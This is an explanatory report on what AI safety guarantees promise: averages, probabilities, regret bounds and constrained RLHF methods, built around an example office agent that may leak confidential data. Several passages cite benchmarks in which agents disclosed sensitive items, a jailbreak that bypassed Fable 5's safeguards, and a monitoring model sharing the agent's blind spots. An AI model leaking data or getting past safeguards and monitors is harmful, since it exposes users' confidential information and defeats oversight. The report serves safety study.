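# Eventually safe, safe on average, or safe every time: what AI safety guarantees promise

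## What a safety guarantee promises, and over what

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will never cause a specified harm, or will cause it no more often than some limit, together with grounds for believing the claim. The grounds may be a mathematical proof, a training method with known properties, test results, or a written argument that draws on all of these. Several research fields produce such guarantees. Safe reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system meets a precise description of correct behaviour. Statistical testing estimates failure rates from samples. Safety cases, which AI developers adopted from industries such as nuclear power, are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

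These fields use "safe" to mean different things. It can mean that harm is rare on average, unlikely in any one use, certain to stop after enough learning, or impossible as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A system can meet one of these definitions and badly fail another.

The rest of this report uses one example. A company operates an office agent, a language model that reads staff email, calendars and files and, on request, writes replies, sends documents and books meetings. One task from request to completion is an episode, and the agent completes 1,000 episodes a day, every day of the year. The harm event is the specific bad outcome that the guarantee is about, in this case a leak of confidential data to someone who should not have it. The exposure is the number of episodes over the period that a decision covers, which is 365,000 for a decision about one year.

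An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action, or the probability of each possible action, given what has happened so far. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions, and gives every episode a fixed number of steps. For agents built on language models, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) instead defines the policy as acting on a context, which consists of the original request and everything the agent's tools have returned so far.

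### What the claim has to name

"The office agent is safe" can't be checked until we specify, among other things, which harm it refers to. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. A vendor may mean that the agent never writes abuse, while the customer thinks it means the agent never leaks a contract. "Leak" also needs defining, because the same calendar entry can be fine to send to a spouse and wrong to send to a manager. The harm event therefore has to specify the recipient as well as the data.

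What a guarantee promises also depends on whether it applies per action, per task or per year. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran language models through simulated office tasks in which the agent had to pass on some of the items it retrieved and withhold others. OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the sensitive items, and at least one sensitive item in 27.8% of the tasks. Both figures describe the same runs, so someone could truthfully make the model look safer or less safe by choosing which one to quote. The rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a user's applications. One of them leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios but declined to act in 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted.

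The inputs matter at least as much. Goel and Gurevych found an average leakage rate of 67.9% across all fifteen agents, using scenarios from a search that kept a scenario when a stand-in agent both finished the task and disclosed something it should have withheld. They treat the rates from this stress test as a way to rank agents, not as estimates of leakage in ordinary use. A reassuring number can be just as narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the company's language model Fable 5, blocked a certain technique for getting round the safeguards in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to the one technique, which outside researchers had reported a few weeks earlier, and not to attacks in general.

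Anyone who states a probability must also specify what is random. For the office agent, this includes which tasks arrive, which words the language model samples and how the outside world replies. It may also include the training run that produced the policy or the sample of tasks used to test it. These sources of randomness are not interchangeable. Suppose one agent leaks with probability 1% on any request, while another always leaks on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Both leak at the same rate over a random mix of requests, but anyone who has found one of the second agent's bad requests can make it leak at will. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure the probability that one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour across the model's repeated answers, which they call an elicitation probability. They find many queries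 where it is small but above zero, including attempted attacks that the model nearly always refuses.

The line between input and chance is partly a matter of choice. Franco and Gershenson note that anyone can turn a randomised agent into a deterministic one by supplying the random bits as part of its input. A claim about "every input" then also covers every possible value of those bits, which is much more than most people mean by it.

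A claim also needs a start time and, usually, an end. "No leaks" might hold from the first day of deployment, or only after the agent has learned from its mistakes. The end matters because small risks at each step add up over many steps. *AI Harness* (2026), a paper on certifying agents built from large pretrained models, argues that a safety check with a nonzero chance of missing a failure at each step can support a claim about a limited number of steps but not, by itself, about an unlimited run.

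Finally, every form of guarantee depends on assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the strictest method, as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds this dependence into its definition, in which three components produce a guarantee: a world model, which gives the possible consequences of each action; a safety specification, which scores a policy between 0 and 1 against that model; and a verifier, which computes or estimates the score. If the world model omits the shared printer on the third floor, the guarantee does not cover documents that the agent prints there. *AI Harness* likewise says that a way of failing that the designers left out of their description must be counted as a mistake in the specification, not as one of the rare events to which they had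 assigned a probability.

A safety guarantee can also depend on assumptions about things outside the software. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who work with it and the pressures on them. An office agent with a careful employee reading its outgoing mail is a different system from the same agent with nobody reading it. Sometimes the assumptions are not stated. One commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked for the key assumptions behind the word "safe" and guessed at two: that the world fits a standard mathematical model of decisions, and that a human can recognise which actions lead to catastrophe.

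Put together, these parts make a sentence with blanks:

> Given *these assumptions*, *this harm event*, counted per *this unit*, stays within *this limit* on *these inputs*, from *this start time* and for *this long*. Any probability refers to *this source of chance*.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as a sample claim that a system "is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This states the use and the setting, which partly specifies the inputs and the assumptions. It does not specify the harm event, the unit, the period or the limit. The paper rightly treats such a claim as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it.

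### Six ways to fill in the sentence

The company could make any of six claims about leaks if it assumes that requests will keep arriving in the same mix as last quarter and that the mail system delivers only to the addresses the agent enters.

- On average: the expected number of confidential records that the agent leaks per task is at most one in a million.
- With high probability: the probability that a task contains any leak at all is at most one in a million.
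- Eventually: the agent keeps learning on the job, and after some day, which the claim does not name, it never leaks again.
- At every moment: with probability 1, no confidential record lies exposed at any step of any task.
- In every episode: with probability 1, no confidential record lies exposed when a task ends.
- For every input: no request, email or file, however unlikely or malicious, leads the agent to leak.

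The expected number, or expectation, is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it may be a number that no one ever observes. If a task leaks 1,000 records with probability one in a billion and otherwise leaks nothing, the expectation is one record per million tasks, which is exactly the limit in the claim about averages. The chance of a leak in that task is a thousand times smaller than the limit in the claim about probability.

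The claims about moments and episodes come apart when harm can be undone. An agent that drops a salary file into a shared folder by mistake and removes it two steps later has kept the promise about the end of the task and broken the promise about every moment. (If the company counts a record as leaked for good once anyone could have opened it, the difference disappears.)

If a guarantee holds "with probability 1", or "almost surely", the assumed model gives its exceptions a total probability of zero. Exceptions may still be possible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could in principle land heads every time, even though the probability of that is zero. This distinction rarely matters for an agent that works through a limited number of tasks. The choice of model matters much more, since a model can give an event zero probability merely because nobody thought of it. A claim about every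 input doesn't depend on how likely any input is, but it does need a definition of which inputs count.

### From one task to a year

People usually state a failure rate per task and make decisions about a year. To get from one to the other, let *p* be the probability that a task contains a leak, and assume for now that tasks are independent, so that a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. One task passes without a leak with probability 1 − *p*. Two tasks both pass with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* tasks all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

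> P(at least one leak in *n* tasks) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, the expected number of tasks with a leak over the office agent's year is 365,000 × 0.000001 = 0.365. The probability of no leaks is 0.999999 to the power of 365,000, or about 0.69, so the chance of at least one is 31%. On any single day that chance is only 0.1%, so the agent will probably go months without a leak. If ten companies run the same agent at the same volume, the chance that at least one of them has a leak within the year is about 97%.

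The same calculation, done in reverse, gives the *p* a company needs to meet a yearly target. For the chance of any leak in the year to be no more than 1%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be at least 0.99 with *n* = 365,000, so *p* can be at most about one in 36 million.

Real tasks do not all carry the same risk. Jones and colleagues use the more general formula, which gives each query its own probability of failure and multiplies the chances of passing. For the office agent, as long as tasks are independent and the expected number of leaks stays at 0.365, uneven risks can move the chance of a leak during the year only between 31% and 36.5%. It reaches 36.5% when a single task carries all the risk. The number of tasks matters much more than how the risk is spread among them. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process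 billions a day.

Independence is a strong assumption, but we can bound the yearly risk without it. By Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can be too high, because it counts a year with two leaks twice and a year with five leaks five times, but it can never be too low. For the office agent the sum is 0.365, so the chance of a leak during the year is at most 36.5%, however the tasks depend on one another. To guarantee at most 1% this way, *p* must be no more than 0.01 divided by 365,000, or one in 36.5 million. At risks this low, the requirement is barely stricter than the one for independent tasks. At high risk the bound becomes uninformative. If *p* is one in 100,000, the sum is 3.65, and every probability is already at most 1.

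The same addition works across the actions within a task. If a task has fifty actions and each has at most a one in 50 million chance of leaking, the task has at most a one in a million chance of leaking.

If leaks are dependent, the true chance of any leak can be far below the bound. For example, an agent might have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a hidden flaw that makes it leak in every task. Each task still has a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, and the expected number for the year is still 0.365. But the chance of any leak during the year is now one in a million, and a year with any leaks would have 365,000 of them. The test by Fu and colleagues, which by default gave each task four sensitive items, seems to show milder clustering. If each item leaked independently 11.2% of the time, about 38% of tasks would have a leak, and Boole's upper bound is 45%. The measured rate was 27.8%,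 which suggests that leaks tended to fall in the same tasks.

Boole's inequality bounds the chance of at least one failure without assuming that the failures are independent, but multiplying to get the chance that two failures both happen does need an assumption about how they are related. Suppose the one-in-a-million figure came from multiplying two rates: the agent tries to send something confidential in one task in 1,000, and a second model that reviews the outgoing mail misses one such attempt in 1,000. The multiplication is sound only if that miss rate holds for the attempts this agent makes. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent, it may miss all of them, and the expected number of leaks in a year rises from 0.365 to 365. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong, and that more accurate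 models did so more. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both missed. This measures agreement once both have failed, not how often they fail together, so it can't supply a replacement for the one-in-1,000 miss rate, but it does give reason to doubt that the two rates can be multiplied.

### The order of "for every" and "there exists"

Many safety claims contain both a "for every" and a "there exists", and swapping them changes the claim. Compare:

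> For every safeguard, there exists a prompt that defeats it.
>
> There exists a prompt that defeats every safeguard.

If a single prompt defeats every safeguard, then each safeguard can be defeated by some prompt, but the reverse does not hold. If a company puts three safeguards in a row, and three prompts each defeat only a different one, then every safeguard can be defeated. Yet none of those prompts gets through, because the other two safeguards stop it. Only a prompt that defeats all three would get through.

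The distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 after a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber capabilities. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrower jailbreaks, which work in specific circumstances. The range here covers capabilities rather than safeguards, but the logic is the same, and the two statements are consistent. Neither means that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

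Order also matters for claims about time. If "in every run of the agent, there is a day after which it never leaks", that day can differ from run to run, and there may be no date by which all runs have stopped leaking. "There is a day after which no run of the agent leaks" sets one date for all runs. Similarly, a guarantee that the probability of a leak is at most ε (epsilon), the tolerated rate of harm, is stronger if it holds on every request than if it holds only over the usual mix of requests. With ε at 1%, the agent that always leaks on 1% of requests satisfies the weaker guarantee but fails the stronger one.

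The table sets out the six forms with the names that later sections use.

| Form | What stays within a limit | What the limit ranges over | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Mean amount of harm per task | All tasks and chance outcomes, pooled | Expected-cost constraint |
| With high probability | Chance that a task contains a leak | Tasks from a stated mix | Chance constraint |
| Eventually | Leaks after some unnamed day | The far end of an unlimited run | Asymptotic guarantee |
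| At every moment | Running total of harm | Every step of every task, with probability 1 | Anytime constraint |
| In every episode | Total harm when the task ends | Every task, with probability 1 | Almost-sure constraint |
| For every input | Whether a leak can happen at all | Every input in a defined set, likely or not | Proof against a specification |

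## Safe on average: limits on expected harm

An expected-cost constraint limits the average amount of harm per episode. To set one up, designers assign a number, the cost, to each step the agent takes. For the office agent, the cost of a step could be the number of confidential records it leaks. Adding up the steps gives the total cost of the episode, *C*. Training then looks for the policy that earns the most reward, a score for useful work, while keeping the average total cost within a limit *d*:

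> maximise E[total reward] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without causing serious accidents. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) described a limit on expected cost as the field's typical definition of safety, but objected that it treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones.

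### Why training methods use averages

Cost has the same form as reward: both are sums over the steps of an episode, averaged over episodes. A training algorithm can therefore subtract one from the other. It multiplies the cost by a number λ (lambda), called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on a single score:

> reward − λ × cost

The multiplier acts as a price on harm. If λ is 2, leaking a record pays off only when it brings in more than 2 points of reward. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training. After each round it measures the average cost of the current policy and applies this update:

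> new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (average cost − *d*))

Here α (alpha) is a small number that sets how fast the penalty weight changes. With a limit of 25, an α of 0.01 and a measured average of 45, the weight rises by 0.2, and the next round of training penalizes harm more heavily. When the average is below the limit, the weight falls and training shifts back towards reward. The maximum with zero prevents a negative weight, which would reward the agent for doing harm.

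If doing less harm means earning less reward, the best policy under the constraint causes as much expected harm as the limit allows. A company that sets the limit at 25 should therefore expect average harm close to 25.

Averages also make the mathematics easier. If an agent tosses a coin before each task to choose between two policies, its expected harm is exactly halfway between theirs. Because of this linearity, the right penalty on harm achieves the same best reward as enforcing the limit directly, if at least one policy's average harm is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

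### What an average implies about bad episodes

Suppose the limit is an average of 25 leaked records per task, and two policies both meet it. The first leaks exactly 25 records in every task. The second leaks nothing in 97.5% of tasks and 1,000 records in the other 2.5%, so its average is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. The office agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, so under the second policy it would leak 1,000 records about 25 times a day.

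The average does put some limit on how common bad episodes can be. For any cost that can't be negative, and any positive threshold *a*, Markov's inequality gives

> P(*C* ≥ *a*) ≤ E[*C*] / *a*

If a share *p* of episodes each cause harm of at least *a*, they alone add at least *p* × *a* to the average, so *p* can't exceed the average divided by *a*. If the average is 25 records per task, at most 2.5% of tasks can leak 1,000 records or more, and the second policy reaches that bound exactly. At most 25% can leak 100 or more. For a threshold of 25 or less, the bound is 100% or higher, so it sets no limit, and the first policy does leak in every task.

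Markov's inequality is more useful when the limit is small. Every leak involves at least one record, so the chance of any leak in a task is at most the expected number of leaked records. If the office agent leaks at most one record per million tasks on average, the chance that a task contains a leak is at most one in a million. A low chance of a leak does not guarantee a low expected number of leaked records, because a rare leak can expose many records.

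The average here is the true average over the tasks the agent will face, and a measured average can be far from it. Suppose one task in a million leaks ten million records. These tasks add 10 records per task to the true average, but a random test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the measured average leaves out those 10 records per task.

### The mean of the worst cases

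Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, is the average harm in the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. For the policy that sometimes leaks 1,000 records, the worst 5% of tasks includes the 2.5% with a large leak and another 2.5% with no leak, so the measure is 500. For the policy that always leaks 25 records, it is 25. Only the second policy meets a limit of 25 on this measure. Under that limit, a policy could leak 1,000 records on at most 0.125% of tasks, a twentieth of what the same limit on the plain average allows.

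The 5% share can be changed. At 100% the measure is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. A small share needs more data, since a test of 1,000 tasks has only 50 cases in its worst 5%. Some offsetting also remains within the worst 5%, where, in the example, tasks without any leak lower the average from 1,000 to 500.

At the 95% level, the similarly named value at risk is the smallest amount of harm that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. It is zero for the policy with occasional large leaks, because that policy leaks nothing in 97.5% of its tasks.

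### Safe RLHF and the relaxed constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on a score learned from people's judgements of its answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits that score in two. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative one.

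Dai and colleagues started with a strict constraint that the cost be at most zero for every prompt and every response. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over all prompts and responses instead. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that the strict constraint is difficult because it requires a neural network to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. They name four earlier papers that relaxed the constraint in this way, and they do the same.

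Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. They describe this limit as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. Lowering it may well reduce that probability in practice, but it does not put a useful bound on it, because costs can be negative and Markov's inequality requires nonnegative values. If half the responses score −16 and half score +10, the average is −3 and half the responses are harmful. Even if no score could fall below −20, adding 20 to every score and applying the inequality would guarantee only that at most 85% of responses are harmful.

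The method nevertheless worked well in their experiment. On a set of evaluation prompts, human annotators marked 53.08% of answers from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, as harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. The constraint was only partly responsible, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that produced harmful answers, and added them to the training set. But adjusting the weight on harm during training did help. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low weights sacrificed harmlessness, very high ones sacrificed helpfulness, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

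### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called the weakness of this relaxation "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. They call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" if every answer's cost is at most zero.

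To see whether this matters in training, Peng and colleagues took a model whose average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit on the average did not make it safer. When the average is below the limit, the multiplier update reduces the weight on harm, so training concentrates on helpfulness. Even a large weight doesn't favor fixing unsafe answers, because moving a safe answer from −10 to −12 improves the training objective as much as moving an unsafe one from +5 to +3.

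Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

> *C*⁺ = max(*C*, 0)

The costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model now fails. Non-negative costs average to zero only if every cost is zero, except in cases that have probability zero. Requiring E[*C*⁺] = 0 therefore restores the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up.

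In each round, the algorithm sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe answers, and on helpfulness minus λ times the cost for the unsafe ones. λ rises as long as unsafe answers remain and never falls, though the researchers cap it to keep training manageable. No policy can have an average rectified cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers does not cover this procedure.

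Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small language models. The safe shares in the fourth column come from a cost model, and those in the last column from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
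| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model is well below the limit of zero on average, but 23% of its answers are unsafe. For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and the rectified version reach similar averages, but the rectified version cuts the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%. It also scores higher on helpfulness for both models.

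The same cost model guided the training and graded the answers, which probably inflates both methods' safety scores. GPT-4o, tested on mostly different prompts, rated far fewer answers safe but ranked the two methods in the same order. None of the trained models is critically safe. The equivalence with the strict constraint holds for a perfect solution to the training problem, which real training does not reach.

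### Later variants

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit, which has a much weaker effect than penalizing each answer that exceeds it. If the limit is zero, answers with costs of −10 and +5 would incur no penalty, because their average is negative. The paper states that its method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample, because a worst-case limit on every response would make training brittle. It proves that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the average cost within a chosen margin of the limit.

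The scale that Pandit and colleagues use to score harm may help more than their penalty. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer can't offset a bad one with a large negative score, and Markov's inequality applies again. For example, if the average score is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher.

A limit on expected harm is only as reliable as the scores used to measure harm. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply is that this takes a lockpick and that it would be better to call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this harmless reply as unsafe.

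*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) moved the constraint towards the worst cases. The method ranks a model's answers from lowest to highest cost and gives each rank a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the highest-cost answers produces conditional value at risk. Training then pushes the weighted cost below that of a reference model. With conditional value at risk, 97% of answers were safe according to the cost model, against 93% for Safe RLHF. But the average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so ranking the two models by average cost would favour the one with more unsafe answers.

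The improvement came with some loss of helpfulness. It is also less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. There GPT-4o-mini rated the new model's answer less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Other recent work still limits the ordinary average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test of whether the trained model's average cost meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint without retraining the model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

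Finding the right value of λ is easy in this setting, because average harm never rises as λ rises. A simple search on a small set of prompts is enough, and for one Llama model it gave λ = 0.6. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The chosen value can be wrong, however, if the prompts in real use differ from those in the search. No comparably simple search exists for a limit on every possible response, which helps explain why limits on the average remain popular.

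### When an average is enough

An average is the right thing to limit when harms are small, add up and can be repaired. Suppose harm is measured in minutes that employees spend refiling documents the agent put in the wrong folder. A limit of 25 expected minutes per task keeps the expected total for the year's 365,000 tasks to at most 9.125 million minutes, whether or not the tasks are independent. The company has little reason to care whether every task requires 25 minutes of refiling or one task in forty requires 1,000. If tasks are independent, the yearly total in the second case will almost always be within about 3% of 9.125 million minutes.

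Defenders of averages can also answer the complaint about rare disasters. If a leak of 1,000 records is much worse than 1,000 leaks of one record, the designers should score its harm higher, perhaps at a million instead of 1,000, so that the average reflects how bad it is. This is a fair reply as long as someone can put a sensible number on the harm and estimate how often it happens. The frequency of very rare events is hard to estimate, as the test of 10,000 tasks showed. Many people would also reject the idea that good results elsewhere can make up for a death or a leak that ruins a client.

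An agent that meets a limit on average cost may still be unsafe for some users, and assuming otherwise is the most common mistake. Suppose the legal department sends 1% of the office agent's tasks. The agent could leak 2,500 records in every legal task and none anywhere else, and its average would still be 25. In general, a group that sends a share *s* of the tasks can suffer an average cost as high as *d*/*s*. If costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, there is no such ceiling.

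The company could set a separate limit for each department, but each limit would still be an average over that department's staff and their tasks. When the agent learns on the job, the average may also combine different periods, so that cautious behaviour in one month offsets leaks in another.

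## Violations added up during learning, and how they cancel

If the office agent keeps learning after the company deploys it, its policy and expected cost change from one episode to the next. Some of these policies will probably exceed the limit, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment can't know that an action is harmful until it has tried it. Researchers therefore often accept some violations during learning and try to bound their total. They call the total "regret", a learning theory term for how far a learner falls short of one that knew the best policy from the start.

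Suppose the agent runs for *K* episodes, and let *v*ₖ be the expected cost of the policy it uses in episode *k*, minus the limit. A positive *v*ₖ is a violation, and a negative one means that the policy was safer than it had to be. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compared two ways of adding these up. (A constrained MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that seeks reward under a limit on expected cost.) Later papers call the two totals weak and strong regret:

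> weak regret = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_K
>
> strong regret = max(0, *v*₁) + max(0, *v*₂) + … + max(0, *v*_K)

Suppose an agent exceeds the limit by 1 in every odd-numbered episode and stays 1 below it in every even-numbered one. After 10,000 episodes, its weak regret is 5,000 − 5,000 = 0, while its strong regret is 5,000. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation.

The problem may not show up in the agent's earnings either. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investor with a budget of 0.5 per round who can choose options that cost 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5. Alternating between the first two earns exactly as much as always choosing the third, and both strategies have a weak regret of zero. But the alternating investor overspends by 0.4 every second round, which adds up to 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

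*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds up the signed violations and then applies the "max", which replaces a negative total with zero. Like strong regret, the result can't be negative, but the violations still cancel, so the alternating agent still scores zero.

Cancellation is harmless when the average is the right thing to limit, as with a wireless network's connectivity. But an anaesthetist who gives one patient too much anaesthetic can't make up for it by giving the next patient less.

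### Why the policy in use keeps circling

Lagrangian training, which puts an adjustable penalty λ on harm, naturally produces this kind of alternation. Suppose the office agent can answer a request in two ways. Sending the whole folder earns 1 point and leaks one record. Checking every file first earns nothing and leaks nothing. If the agent may leak at most half a record per task on average, the best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two.

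With a penalty of λ per unit of harm, sending the folder scores 1 − λ and checking scores 0. Suppose λ starts at 0.98 and the step size α is 0.1. Sending the folder scores slightly more, so the agent always does that, and its harm of 1 is 0.5 above the limit. The update raises λ by 0.1 × 0.5, to 1.03. Checking now scores more, so the agent switches to it and the harm falls to 0, and the update lowers λ back to 0.98. The agent repeats these two steps forever. Its average harm is exactly 0.5, as intended, but it never uses the coin toss, and every second policy exceeds the limit by 0.5.

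Practical algorithms usually avoid such abrupt switches. Primal-dual methods change the policy (the primal variable) and the penalty weight (the dual variable) a little at a time, but this introduces a lag. The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy gets down to the limit. The high weight then makes the policy too cautious. The same happens in reverse as the cost rises again, so the policy swings around the solution instead of settling on it. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, changing the step size changed the speed of these swings but not their size.

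### Guarantees for a mixture of past policies

The average over all the policies does approach the solution, and many theorems about primal-dual methods are about this average. They cover a "mixture policy", which runs an episode with one policy picked at random, with equal chances, from all those stored during training. For the alternating agent, the mixture's expected cost is exactly at the limit, because half the stored policies have expected costs 1 above it and half have expected costs 1 below.

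Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, and any single policy may violate the limit badly. If the company draws one policy and keeps it for a year, it has a 50% chance of a year of violations. If it draws a new policy for every task, its average cost will meet the limit, but half its tasks will still run under a policy that exceeds it. It must also store every past policy, which is expensive for a large model. Averaging the parameters of the stored networks into one network would save space, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because a network with averaged parameters doesn't behave like the average of the networks.

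Companies normally deploy the last policy that training produced. A guarantee for that policy needs a separate proof of "last-iterate convergence", meaning that the policies themselves, not just their average, approach the solution.

### Bounds that do not allow cancellation

Efroni and colleagues analysed two families of algorithms. Before each episode, the first solves a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The solution is the best policy that meets the limit under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. Any violation then comes from errors in the model, which shrink as data accumulate. If the excess in episode *k* is about 1/√*k*, for example, the total over *K* episodes is about 2√*K*. The researchers proved a bound of this order on strong regret.

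Linear programs take a lot of computation to solve when there are many states, so most practical algorithms use Lagrangian methods. Efroni and colleagues could bound only weak regret for these methods. They believed this limitation came from the optimisation method rather than a gap in their proof, and they left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first positive answer. Its method adds a squared penalty, which stops the policy from jumping between extremes, and its strong regret grows like √*K*. The designers must already have a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, and must know a lower bound on that margin. For a racing car that must stay on the track, this policy could be to drive very slowly. The agent runs it to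 collect data before exploring. The method also needs more computation per episode than a primal-dual one.

The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues gives the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual method. The bound requires only that some policy meets the safety limit with room to spare. The method gives the agent a small bonus for randomness and pulls the penalty weight λ slightly towards zero. In the folder example, the bonus makes the probability of sending the folder fall smoothly as λ rises, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 when λ passes 1. With small enough steps, the agent can then settle close to the coin toss.

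The average settles slightly on the wrong side, though. If the two terms have strength 0.01, it settles at about 0.51 records instead of 0.5. A longer run therefore needs weaker terms, but weaker terms damp the swings more slowly. This trade-off is partly why the proved bound, *K*^0.93, is so much worse than √*K*.

The researchers generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward conflicted with the constraint. They ran their method and the standard one five times each, for 4,000 episodes per run. The standard method kept swinging above the limit, while the new method's swings died down. But the standard method did better on weak regret, so a comparison on that measure would favor the method that kept violating the limit. The researchers tuned the settings by hand because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show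 a benefit.

Later in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues lowered the bound for an efficient primal-dual method to √*K* in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their penalty on harm is zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit, and otherwise a single fixed value high enough that no policy can gain by violating the limit. To set that value, the designers must know how far below the limit the safest policy stays.

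A √*K* bound on strong regret does not by itself guarantee that the last policy stays within the limit. Over 10,000 episodes, a total violation of 100 could come from 100 episodes that each exceed the limit by 1, including the last one.

### A safety margin that shrinks

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combined a last-iterate guarantee with a total violation that hardly grows. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, aims below the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. It also uses the two stabilising terms from the 2024 method, which fade over time.

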